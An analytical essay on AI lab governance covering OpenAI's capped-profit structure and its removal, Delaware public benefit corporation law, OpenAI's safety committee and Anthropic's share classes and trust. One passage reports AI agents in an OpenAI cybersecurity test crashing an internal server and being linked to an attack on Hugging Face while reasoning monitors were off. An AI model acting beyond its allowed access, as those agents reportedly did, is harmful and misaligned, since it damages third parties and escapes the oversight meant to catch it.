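OpenAI was then a nonprofit, so the nondistribution constraint stopped it from selling anyone a share of its surplus. When OpenAI announced its new structure that March, it said it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff, and that no existing legal form struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission. It therefore created OpenAI LP, a partnership that could pay investors and employees a return up to a limit, and called it a "capped-profit" company.

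### The terms of 2019

The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the partnership's duty to the 2018 Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at any one time, and those who did couldn't vote on decisions where the partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts.

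OpenAI agreed on a cap with each partner in advance. For the first round of investors, the cap was 100 times their investment, and everything above it belonged to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million would therefore reach the cap at $1 billion, as TechCrunch calculated at the time. If that investor's share of the profits came to $400 million, they would keep all of it. If it came to $3 billion, they would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

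Later caps are poorly documented. OpenAI expected them to be lower. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested that July, was not part of the first round. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a law review article sceptical of such structures, Weiss could cite only a press rumour that Microsoft's cap was 20 times its investment. An online post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". It also mentions a press report, which OpenAI has not acknowledged, that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. If that report was right, a cap of 100 times would have grown to about 250 times after five years and 620 times after ten.

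### How a cap changes the value of a gamble

Suppose investors can back a safe plan that returns 50 times their money for certain, or a risky plan that returns 600 times their money with probability 0.1 and returns nothing otherwise. Without a cap, the risky plan returns 0.1 × 600 = 60 times their money on average, so investors who care only about the average will prefer it. With returns capped at 100 times their money, the risky plan's average falls to 0.1 × 100 = 10, and they will prefer the safe plan.

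Now suppose the risky plan returns 90 times investors' money with probability 0.6. Its expected return is 54 times their money with or without the cap, because 90 is below it, so investors will choose the plan either way.

| Plan | Average return without a cap | Average return with a cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times for certain | 50 | 50 |
| 600 times with probability 0.1 | 60 | 10 |
| 90 times with probability 0.6 | 54 | 54 |

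Under a cap of 100, a gamble has to succeed more than half the time to beat a certain return of 50. A lower cap rules out more gambles. At 80, the plan with a 0.6 chance of success would be worth 48, and investors would choose the safe plan. A cap that started at 100 and rose by 20% a year would gradually rule out fewer gambles. After nine years it would be about 516, and the plan with a 0.1 chance of success would be worth more than 50 again.

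However, the cap shifts some of the temptation to gamble to the nonprofit instead of removing it. The nonprofit gets nothing from the safe plan, because the return of 50 is below the cap. The risky plan has a 0.1 probability of returning 600, which would give the nonprofit the 500 above the cap, so it is worth 50 to the nonprofit on average. A nonprofit that wanted only money would therefore choose the gamble. OpenAI's directors had a duty to the mission, which is a reason, independent of the cap, to expect better of them.

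Risk in these calculations also means the chance that investors lose money, which is different from the danger to everyone else. A plan might reliably return 60 times investors' money while exposing strangers to a small chance of a terrible accident. Investors would prefer it to a safer plan that returned 50 times, and a cap of 100 times would not change their preference.

Weiss argues that a cap can even turn investors against safety measures. In his example, two shareholders each own half of a company worth $100 million. A new safety feature has an even chance of raising the company's value to $120 million or lowering it to $90 million, a gain of $5 million on average. An uncapped shareholder expects to gain $2.5 million and supports the feature. A shareholder whose payout is capped at $50 million gains nothing in the good outcome and loses $5 million in the bad one, an expected loss of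 $2.5 million, and so opposes the feature.

The example works because this feature makes the company's value less certain, whereas many safety measures make it more certain. Suppose instead that the company has a 10% chance of an accident that would make it worthless, and will otherwise be worth $120 million. Spending $12 million would prevent the accident and leave the company worth $108 million for certain. The uncapped shareholder expects $54 million either way. The capped shareholder expects $45 million without the spending and $50 million with it, and so has more reason to support it. A cap makes investors more cautious about money, but whether this helps safety depends on the decision they face.

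Weiss's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a cap limits only what investors earn from their stake, and some of them want other things. Microsoft got a licence to OpenAI's technology and could profit from that licence however low its cap was. According to figures Weiss cites, deals involving corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the capital that went into generative AI start-ups in 2023. In a survey of 79 corporate investment arms, only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims such as early access to technology. Capping the returns of a company that invests to get new models sooner does not make it more willing to wait for them.

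### Limits on payouts and limits on danger

Investors have ordinary profit motives until their returns reach the cap. After that, the company resembles a nonprofit because they can receive no more money. OpenAI was far from paying out profits on that scale. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an October 2025 article in the newsletter Obsolete, reports a projection that OpenAI would burn through $115 billion in cash by 2029.

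The cap limits how much investors receive, but it doesn't require the lab to do any safety testing. Suppose the invented lab, which earns 100 − *s*² million dollars after *s* extra weeks of tests, caps its investors' payout at $84 million. If the lab releases its model at once, the investors get $84 million and the nonprofit gets $16 million. If it waits four weeks, the investors still get $84 million and the nonprofit gets nothing. The investors therefore have no financial reason to object to the first four weeks of testing, although a fifth would cost them $9 million. The nonprofit's board decides how long to test, and it will release at once if it wants money for good causes, or wait if it cares more about safety.

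On the constraint view, the cap is a real constraint, but only on payouts, so a lab could obey it and still release an untested model. The cap fits the service view better, since investors get a generous but limited reward and the rest serves the mission. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, described revenue this way in 2019, when he told Fortune that OpenAI licensed technology to fund its work on AGI and wouldn't license anything if doing so was contrary to the mission. The cap also fits the weighted-objectives view. If the board gives some weight to investors' returns, a binding cap means that waiting doesn't reduce those returns, so the board will test for longer.

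### Why OpenAI gave up the cap

In May 2025, Altman wrote to employees that OpenAI would move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". In the letter, which OpenAI (2025) published, he said the capped structure had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He also said that making OpenAI's services available to everyone required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. Fortune (2025) reported that he also expected easier access to capital to help with mergers and acquisitions.

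Altman's point about competition is partly right. A 100x cap exists to deal with enormous profits, and a company with several strong rivals is less likely to make them. But if the cap would never limit their returns, investors had no reason to ask for its removal, and they apparently did ask. Weiss cites a Reuters report that a $6.6 billion funding round in 2024 depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the cap within two years.

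Removing the caps is easier to understand for later investors, whose caps were lower. Suppose an investment has a 20% chance of returning 20 times the money and otherwise returns nothing. Without a cap, it returns 4 times the money on average. With a cap of 5 times, it returns 0.2 × 5 = 1 times the money, so the investor only breaks even on average and would do better at a rival with no cap. Competition for capital can therefore make a low cap impractical even when the directors are sincere about the mission. This is a weaker reason to remove the cap of 100 times for investors who had already paid in 2019.

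Those early investors had a lot to gain. Advisor Perspectives (2025) named Khosla Ventures, Infosys and Peter Thiel among them, and contrasted them with Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, who was investing $30 billion at a high valuation. A hundredfold return on $30 billion would be $3 trillion, so a cap at that level would have mattered little to him.

Critics thought that OpenAI was giving investors what they wanted at the public's expense. *Not For Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, opposed the original plan, warning that it would transfer control of AGI from a charity to a for-profit enterprise. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* traces the plan partly to investors' unease about the nonprofit's control after its board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023. OpenAI dropped its plan to end that control but still removed the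 cap.

Altman's letter suggests that OpenAI had also changed its idea of what its service was. In 2019 it thought it could do most good by developing new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to leave the question of how to pay investors until it had created safe AGI. By 2025, Altman was describing ChatGPT's popularity as one of the most direct fulfilments of the mission he could imagine. If OpenAI's service is to reach more people, growth serves the mission almost by definition, and a rule that makes capital harder to raise looks like an obstacle.

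### What the nonprofit received instead

Before the restructuring, the nonprofit had a right to all profits above the caps and, according to 2023 reporting, about 2% of the equity. In their place, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

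Whether this was a good exchange depends mostly on how valuable OpenAI becomes. OpenAI hasn't published the caps, so suppose, purely for illustration, that together they would have limited everyone except the nonprofit to $2 trillion. Leaving out the warrant and any new shares, the two arrangements compare as follows:

| What OpenAI eventually pays its owners | Nonprofit's share under the old terms | Nonprofit's share under the new terms |
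|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $40 billion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

On these assumptions, the new terms are better for the nonprofit until the total reaches about $2.7 trillion, and much worse after that. If the total could only be $500 billion or $5 trillion, the old terms would be worth more on average as long as the chance of $5 trillion was at least 7%. Obsolete's claim that the caps "might have ultimately delivered trillions to the nonprofit" is therefore plausible, but only if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable. The cap was designed for that outcome, since OpenAI told its first investors that it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its partners.

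One clear advantage of the new stake is that the Foundation can spend money sooner. Taylor emphasised this when he announced the change, and Not For Private Gain agreed in September 2026, when the stake was worth close to $200 billion. The critics still regarded the restructuring as a major loss for the public. They also regretted that Microsoft's licence no longer excluded AGI. Under the old terms, the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI at all.

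The exchange also affects the nonprofit's incentives. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant's 15-year deadline rewards speed and might bias the committee that can halt a release. The old claim, like the warrant, would have paid out mainly if profits were very high, but it had no deadline. The ordinary shares also give the Foundation much more to lose from delay in an ordinary year. When four weeks of tests cost the invented lab $16 million, an owner of 2% bears $320,000 and an owner of 26% bears about $4.2 million. The Foundation's directors are still supposed to put the mission first.

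### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and later founded a rival, xAI, sued in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of having "stole[n] a charity" and enriched themselves through the for-profit arm. He wanted the court to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove both men from their leadership roles and undo the restructuring (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

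On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury in Oakland, California, unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The jury decided that any harm to Musk came before the cut-off dates, which International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives as August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, depending on the claim.

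 The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims.

The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk's gifts came with no promise that it would remain a nonprofit, and that he had pushed for a for-profit company himself. Two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm. One cited the value it had generated for the nonprofit, about $200 billion according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. That figure shows that the nonprofit is far richer than it would have been without investors, but not that it got a fair price for its claim on profits above the caps.

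Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July 2026, International Business Times still described this appeal as one he had vowed to file. It also reported that xAI's appeal in a separate trade secrets case was under way.

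## The public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation changes what directors owe investors but does not limit what investors can earn. Anthropic has been one from the start, and OpenAI adopted the form to replace its capped-profit company. Both labs use the version that Delaware, the legal home of most large listed American companies, created in 2013.

### Three interests and no weights

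Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets out the law on PBCs in eight short sections. The most important requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation.

*Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026), a client memo from the law firm Gibson Dunn, explains that directors of an ordinary Delaware company may look after other people only as far as this also serves the stockholders. They can therefore pay for safety only up to *x₀*, the level beyond which more safety no longer pays for itself, while a PBC's directors may go further.

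The statute doesn't specify how much further. It writes the weighted-objectives view into law without setting the weights. If the invented lab were a PBC, one board might value a week of tests at $2 million and test for one week, while another might value it at $16 million and test for eight. Both would have balanced the interests. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, points out that the board decides both how to weigh the company's benefits and harms and what to report about them.

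The legislature had a good reason not to specify how much weight each interest should get. Listed PBCs include Lemonade, an insurer that gives to charity, and Warby Parker, which sells glasses and promotes eye health. No single trade-off between profit and public benefit would suit these two companies and an AI lab. A company can set some of the weights in its own certificate, as OpenAI has done. Anthropic's purpose clause doesn't, so its directors balance all three interests on every question, from the price of a subscription to the release of a dangerous model.

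### Who can enforce the balance

A PBC's directors satisfy their duties if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Lawyers call this kind of protection a safe harbour. CNA reports that Anthropic described this one to investors in its listing documents.

The sound-judgment condition is very easy to meet. A Delaware judge interpreted it in 2026 as a ban on waste, a deal in which the company gets essentially nothing for what it gives up. The invented lab could release its model at once, or test for ten weeks and lose its whole profit. Neither choice is obviously waste, since the first brings in money and the second produces a better-tested model.

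The requirement to be disinterested is stricter, but owning the company's stock doesn't usually violate it. A director with a fortune in shares can vote for an early release and keep the safe harbour. But a director who votes on a contract while owning part of the supplier may well lose the safe harbour for that vote. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page from October 2026 harshly critical of the company, Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held equity in Cerebras, a chip maker with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract.

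The people a PBC is supposed to benefit can't enforce the balance, because the statute gives directors no duty to them. Hugging Face, for instance, couldn't sue OpenAI's directors for giving its interests too little weight, whatever claims it might have against the company over the break-in. Only stockholders can bring such a case, and they must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

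Listing therefore greatly reduces how much stock is needed to sue. At Anthropic's first-day value of about $2 trillion, a 2% stake would cost $40 billion, but $2 million of stock, a millionth of the company, is now enough. OpenAI is still unlisted, and at its September 2026 valuation a group of its stockholders would need about $15 billion of shares.

Someone worried about safety could buy $2 million of Anthropic's stock and sue its directors. They would still have to overcome the safe harbour, and even if they won, the directors would rarely have to pay. Certificates of incorporation usually exempt directors from damages except for disloyalty or bad faith, and under the statute a failure to balance is neither unless there is a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise.

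The statute also requires a report to stockholders at least every two years, setting out the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards for measuring progress, facts about that progress, and an assessment of the company's success. But the board chooses the objectives and standards, and also makes the assessment. A lab could aim to publish 30 safety papers, report that it had published 40, and leave out a model release that its own testers thought premature. The company needn't publish the report unless its certificate of incorporation or bylaws require it.

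No law requires an outside audit of a PBC's mission. Some PBCs seek certification from B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental practices. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, that will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. These assessments could reveal a dangerous model, but they don't cover how the directors weighed danger against profit.

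### Selling for less than the best price

For 13 years, no court explained what a PBC's directors owe their stockholders. The first ruling came in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. It concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends money to international students for study in the United States.

MPower's loan agreements required it to hold $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and it had failed to raise new equity. The day before the deadline, two funds that already owned a quarter of its stock and about $109 million of its debt offered it $20 million in return for the right to turn their debt into shares. A committee of three independent directors looked for better offers and then accepted a version of this one. The final price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in MPower's 2021 funding round, and full conversion would give the funds about 85% of the company. Holders of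 more than half the stock had demanded a vote, and the chief executive had recommended one, but MPower didn't hold it.

Stockholders sued, arguing that the committee should have searched harder for a better price. In an ordinary company they could have relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 case that requires directors who are selling control to seek the best price reasonably available. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that a PBC's directors have no such duty, because they can't both maximise the price and balance it against other interests. He then dismissed the case under the safe harbour. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) adds that directors have to inform themselves about all three interests, so a complaint that attacks only the price may not be enough to show that they were uninformed.

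Suppose one bidder offers $120 a share for an AI lab and plans to cut its safety tests, while another offers $100 and agrees to keep them. Directors of an ordinary company selling control would be expected to accept the higher bid, but a PBC's directors may accept the lower one. This gives them some defence against the takeovers that Hart and Zingales worried about.

They may also take the $120. Bebchuk and Tallarita found that directors who were allowed to protect other groups in a sale seldom did so, and a PBC's directors would probably behave much the same unless they had some other reason to put the mission first. The MPower case offers no evidence that PBC directors behave differently. The plaintiffs argued that the committee had done no balancing at all, but Cook rejected the argument because they made it late and without specific facts. He did not have to decide whether the deal was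 good for students.

The law may still change. Gibson Dunn warns against reading too much into an early dismissal of a complaint whose drafters had conceded important points, and a higher court could disagree. Cook also left open whether courts should ask if directors' balancing fell within a range of reasonableness. That test would strengthen the duty, since directors might have to explain how they weighed the public benefit. For now, Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that a disinterested and informed board with a rational purpose should have significant protection and flexibility. This benefits directors whether or not they want to put safety first.

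### The attorneys general's terms

OpenAI's directors have less freedom than Anthropic's. OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. Taylor acknowledged that the company changed that plan in discussion with Delaware and California (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

The states had influence because OpenAI had started as a charity. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings wanted OpenAI's public safety mission to have "primacy" and not be diluted by investors' interests. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for commitments from OpenAI.

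The central provision is the mission-only rule for safety and security issues, and several others support it. The nonprofit kept its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. The company must report publicly on its mission every year, whereas Delaware law requires only a statement to stockholders every two years. The company also can't change its mission without the nonprofit's written approval, and the nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before approving a change.

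Because of these terms, two public officials can act if OpenAI's nonprofit neglects its duties. Anthropic has no charity above it, so enforcing its purpose falls mostly to its stockholders and the LTBT.

### A strict priority inside a balancing duty

On most questions OpenAI's directors can let a large enough profit outweigh some harm to the mission. On safety and security issues, no amount of profit for stockholders is supposed to count. To see how much this matters, we can give the invented lab a mission with two parts. Each extra week of tests prevents $8 million of harm to the public, but a delay also deprives people of a useful model, which costs them *s*²/2 million dollars. The value of testing to the mission is therefore

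8*s* − *s*²/2,

which is highest at eight weeks. Directors who balance the mission against profit, giving both equal weight, will instead maximise

100 − *s*² + 8*s* − *s*²/2,

and stop after about 2.7 weeks. If competition doubles the cost of delay to the lab, so that it earns 100 − 2*s*², they will stop after 1.6 weeks:

| Lab's cost of delay ($ million) | Balancing mission and profit | Mission only |
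|---|---|---|
| *s*² | 2.7 weeks, profit of $93 million | 8 weeks, profit of $36 million |
| 2*s*² | 1.6 weeks, profit of $95 million | 8 weeks, loss of $28 million |

The mission-only board tests for eight weeks in both cases. Like a firm with a safety floor, it resists competitive pressure, but outsiders have no stated number of weeks to check its testing against.

The outcome then depends on whether directors treat the release date as a safety issue. Doing so costs stockholders about $57 million in the easier market and about $123 million in the harder one. Competition therefore gives directors more reason to classify a decision as commercial, and that pressure is greatest when the rule would change the decision most.

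Directors could also classify the decision correctly and still release early. The rule forbids them to consider stockholders' interests, but it doesn't obviously forbid them to consider whether the lab needs revenue to pursue its mission. A director facing a $28 million loss could sincerely argue that a bankrupt lab benefits nobody. This is the service view's argument for revenue, and it is just as open to abuse here.

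The mission is also broader than safety. Jennings's office described it as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI, but the purpose clause in the company's certificate doesn't mention safety. According to Fortune, OpenAI changed its mission statement six times in nine years of tax filings, and the latest version doesn't mention safety either. A director who considers only the mission may therefore weigh the benefits of an early release, such as faster medical research, against its dangers. That is reasonable, but it protects safety less than "safety first" suggests.

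Delaware's statute requires a PBC's directors to balance three interests, but a clause in OpenAI's certificate forbids them to do so on certain questions, and it is uncertain whether the law allows this. The California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI treats the clause as consistent with section 141(a) of Delaware's corporate law, which allows a certificate to change how a company is managed. That may well be right, but the 2026 ruling didn't test it because MPower had no such clause.

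### What counts as a safety and security issue

The agreement with California defines these issues only in part. They include anything the Safety and Security Committee handles in its official role. The committee oversees safety and security "processes and practices" in developing and deploying models. The definition is somewhat circular, since a question clearly counts as a safety issue once the committee takes it up. The mission-only rule can therefore cover more or fewer decisions depending on how active the committee is. A board resolution of September 2024 describes the committee's powers, but OpenAI has not published it.

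A decision about whether an AI agent needs closer supervision during a test surely falls under the rule. It is less clear whether lobbying does, even though a lab that weakens a safety law may do more harm than one that releases a model a week early. In November 2025 Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule didn't explicitly cover lobbying. The group has since asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

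Spending may be the most important uncertain case. Paying for computers may leave a lab with less money for testing a year later, even though the order looks like a commercial decision. If directors weigh the order against stockholders' interests and then consider only the mission when the release date arrives, the earlier decision may have left them little choice.

### OpenAI's first year under the agreements

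Not For Private Gain (2026) assessed OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments in September. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three potentially noncompliant: the mission-only rule, the supply of staff and resources to the nonprofit, and the requirement that most directors be independent. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

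The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial. He said his committee had formally requested delays to models twice, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no pushback. So the committee can delay a release in practice. He didn't give enough detail to show whether the delays were expensive.

The case against OpenAI rests mainly on the attack on Hugging Face. Staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test on 27 June 2026, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed testing three days later, before the attack. The monitors OpenAI uses to read its models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

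These were serious safety mistakes, but they don't show that anyone broke the mission-only rule, which concerns what directors may consider. Staff could have made the same mistakes through carelessness or overconfidence, without considering the share price. It isn't known whether the committee heard about the earlier problems. "Potentially noncompliant" is therefore a fair rating. It also illustrates a weakness of the rule, since proving a breach would require evidence of the directors' reasons, which only the company is likely to have.

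The complaint about resources is easier to check. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". His description is hard to reconcile with an agreement that lets the nonprofit's committee stop a release.

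In its defence, OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that, in an essay published with Altman and Brockman on 30 November, OpenAI also said its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. In the same essay, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control over the future. This explicitly gives human control strict priority, but it is the company's own account of its motives.

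OpenAI has since met one commitment that was still open in the assessment. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert, to the nonprofit's board only, about six weeks before the deadline for a second director who doesn't also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* dismisses this as the bare minimum, since nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to the same page, and may be able to obtain the records that outsiders lack.

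### Leaving the form, and what investors make of it

A PBC can become an ordinary company more easily since Delaware changed its law in 2020. The state used to require a supermajority of stockholders to approve the change, but now only the ordinary rules for amending a certificate apply. Anthropic's co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote, so they could approve the change as stockholders unless the company's certificate requires more than a simple majority. The directors would also have to agree. Under its agreement with California, OpenAI couldn't drop its mission without the nonprofit's approval and notice to the state.

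Some companies have hesitated to become PBCs. Etsy, an online marketplace, said in 2017 that legal uncertainty was one reason it hadn't. The MPower ruling removes some of that uncertainty, mostly in directors' favour.

The public benefit corporation (PBC) form doesn't seem to have deterred investors in the two labs. SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment in OpenAI two months after the restructuring, and Anthropic's share sale succeeded despite its warning to investors about the board. These deals are weak evidence about the form itself, because investors may want a share of a fast-growing AI lab whatever its legal structure. A better test would compare PBCs with similar ordinary companies that raised money at the same time. Even if investors paid the same price for both, the reason would be unclear, since they may believe that safety will be profitable or expect directors to make little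 use of their freedom to put it first.

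## Who decides how much profit to give up

Directors of a public benefit corporation may put safety ahead of profit, but the law doesn't require them to. Their choice therefore depends on who appointed them, who can replace them, and whether the company's staff will carry out their orders.

### Why control matters when a charter is vague

The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed a theory of such choices in papers published in 1986 and 1990. Their theory starts from the fact that contracts are incomplete, because nobody can write down in advance what should happen in every situation. Suppose a charter requires four weeks of tests, and in the fourth week a model does something dangerous that nobody had designed a test for. The charter doesn't cover what to do next, so whoever holds the control rights will decide.

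At the invented lab, investors who care only about profit will release the model at once, founders who value a week of tests at $8 million will wait four weeks, and trustees who value it at $16 million will wait eight. We therefore can't tell from the charter alone what the lab is maximising.

Control rights matter more for safety than for most business decisions, because the people whom a future model might harm can't bargain with the lab. Suppose investors control the lab, and four weeks of tests would cost them $16 million and prevent $32 million of harm. If the people at risk paid the investors $20 million for the delay, both sides would gain. But those people can't get together to make an offer, and most of them don't know they are at risk.

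Control over releases also affects what people are willing to prepare in advance. Suppose a charity could spend $6 million on a test designed for one lab's models, and would value the test at $10 million if the lab used it. If the charity controlled the lab's releases, it would build the test and come out $4 million ahead. But if managers controlled them, they could demand something in return for using the test after the charity had spent its money. An even split of the $10 million would leave the charity with $5 million, less than it spent, so it wouldn't build the test. A safety researcher who might spend two years on a safeguard has a similar worry if product managers can refuse to adopt it.

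### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior who knows too little to judge a proposal will often approve it on trust, so a well-informed subordinate can in effect make many of the decisions.

Suppose a lab's directors have time to study 20% of the questions. On the rest, they accept the managers' recommendation if the managers have done the research, which happens 80% of the time. The directors then decide 20% of the questions and the managers decide 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. On the other 16%, nobody knows enough to act. The managers therefore have most of the real authority, even though the directors have all the formal authority.

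The directors could study more questions themselves, but in Aghion and Tirole's model subordinates do less research when they expect their superiors to overrule them. If the directors study half the questions and the managers research only half in response, the directors decide 50%, the managers decide 25%, and nobody can act on the remaining 25%. Directors who trust their managers' aims may therefore do better to leave them alone. If the managers care mainly about revenue, the directors need their own information, even if they lose some good ideas.

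Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates gain real authority when their superiors are overloaded or a decision is urgent. Both conditions are likely at an AI lab, where part-time directors may have a few days to judge a model that hundreds of people have spent months building.

Their theory is about information, but a board also needs support. Directors who know exactly what they want still can't test a model themselves.

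### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes five classes of common stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
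| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | The seven co-founders' Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC. Any four of the seven can direct the whole 50.1% (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority agrees, Founder LLC splits its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A divided group of founders would therefore leave the decision to the Class A holders.

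Together the founders own about 10% of the company, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), and they have pledged to give away 80% of that stake. They would then own about 2% and still have 50.1% of the vote. Any profit they gave up would come almost entirely from other shareholders. This would make it easier for them to spend on safety, but also on a record-breaking model that few customers need.

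Founder LLC loses its special share once it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Libnanews' *Anthropic* describes a further 450 days before the company takes the share back. Class A holders will then decide general matters, but the trust will keep its right to appoint directors. The board will also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A buyer who wants to replace most directors on such a board usually has to win two annual elections.

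The trust can elect and remove four of the seven directors, and this power has no expiry date. Zvi describes one of the four seats as "trickier" than the others. If the trust needs someone else's consent to fill that seat, it can be sure of filling only three, which is not a majority.

The trustees have no authority over Anthropic's strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They also can't dismiss Amodei directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. But they can appoint directors who might. In 2026 Anthropic announced that the trustees had used this power to put Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on the board.

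Four of the trust's five seats are filled. Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, chairs it. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Zvi thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees may be well placed to notice executives behaving badly, but they probably need others to tell them whether a model is dangerous. Whoever tells them will have some of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

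Few people have both the power and a reason to make the trustees do their job. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that a trust set up for a purpose has no beneficiaries who can sue. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company can sue the trustees, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. These stockholders might object to trustees who cost them money, but they are unlikely to sue them for allowing a profitable but unsafe release.

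### If the trustees and the founders disagree

Suppose the founders want to release a model after four weeks of tests, and the trustees think it needs eight. The trustees can't order a delay, so they have to persuade the four directors they elected. If all four agree, they can outvote the other three directors and delay the release.

If the four directors side with the founders, the trustees can replace them, but finding good replacements may take more than four weeks, and the model may be on sale by then. The power to choose directors is better suited to a long disagreement about how to run the company than to a dispute about one release.

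The founders can't remove the trust's directors with their 50.1%, because that vote covers only the other seats. But Zvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and the employees together to overrule the trust, so the employees could decide who wins a serious dispute. Their Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the stock they have pledged to charity. This gives more votes to people who give more away, although someone who has pledged $50 million of stock to fight malaria still has a good reason to care about the share price.

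If the founders want eight weeks of testing and the trustees want four, the founders are in a much stronger position, because some of them run the company and can continue testing. The trustees could force a release only through directors willing to order it and to replace any executives who refused. A long delay is therefore easier to get when the founders want it than when only the trustees do.

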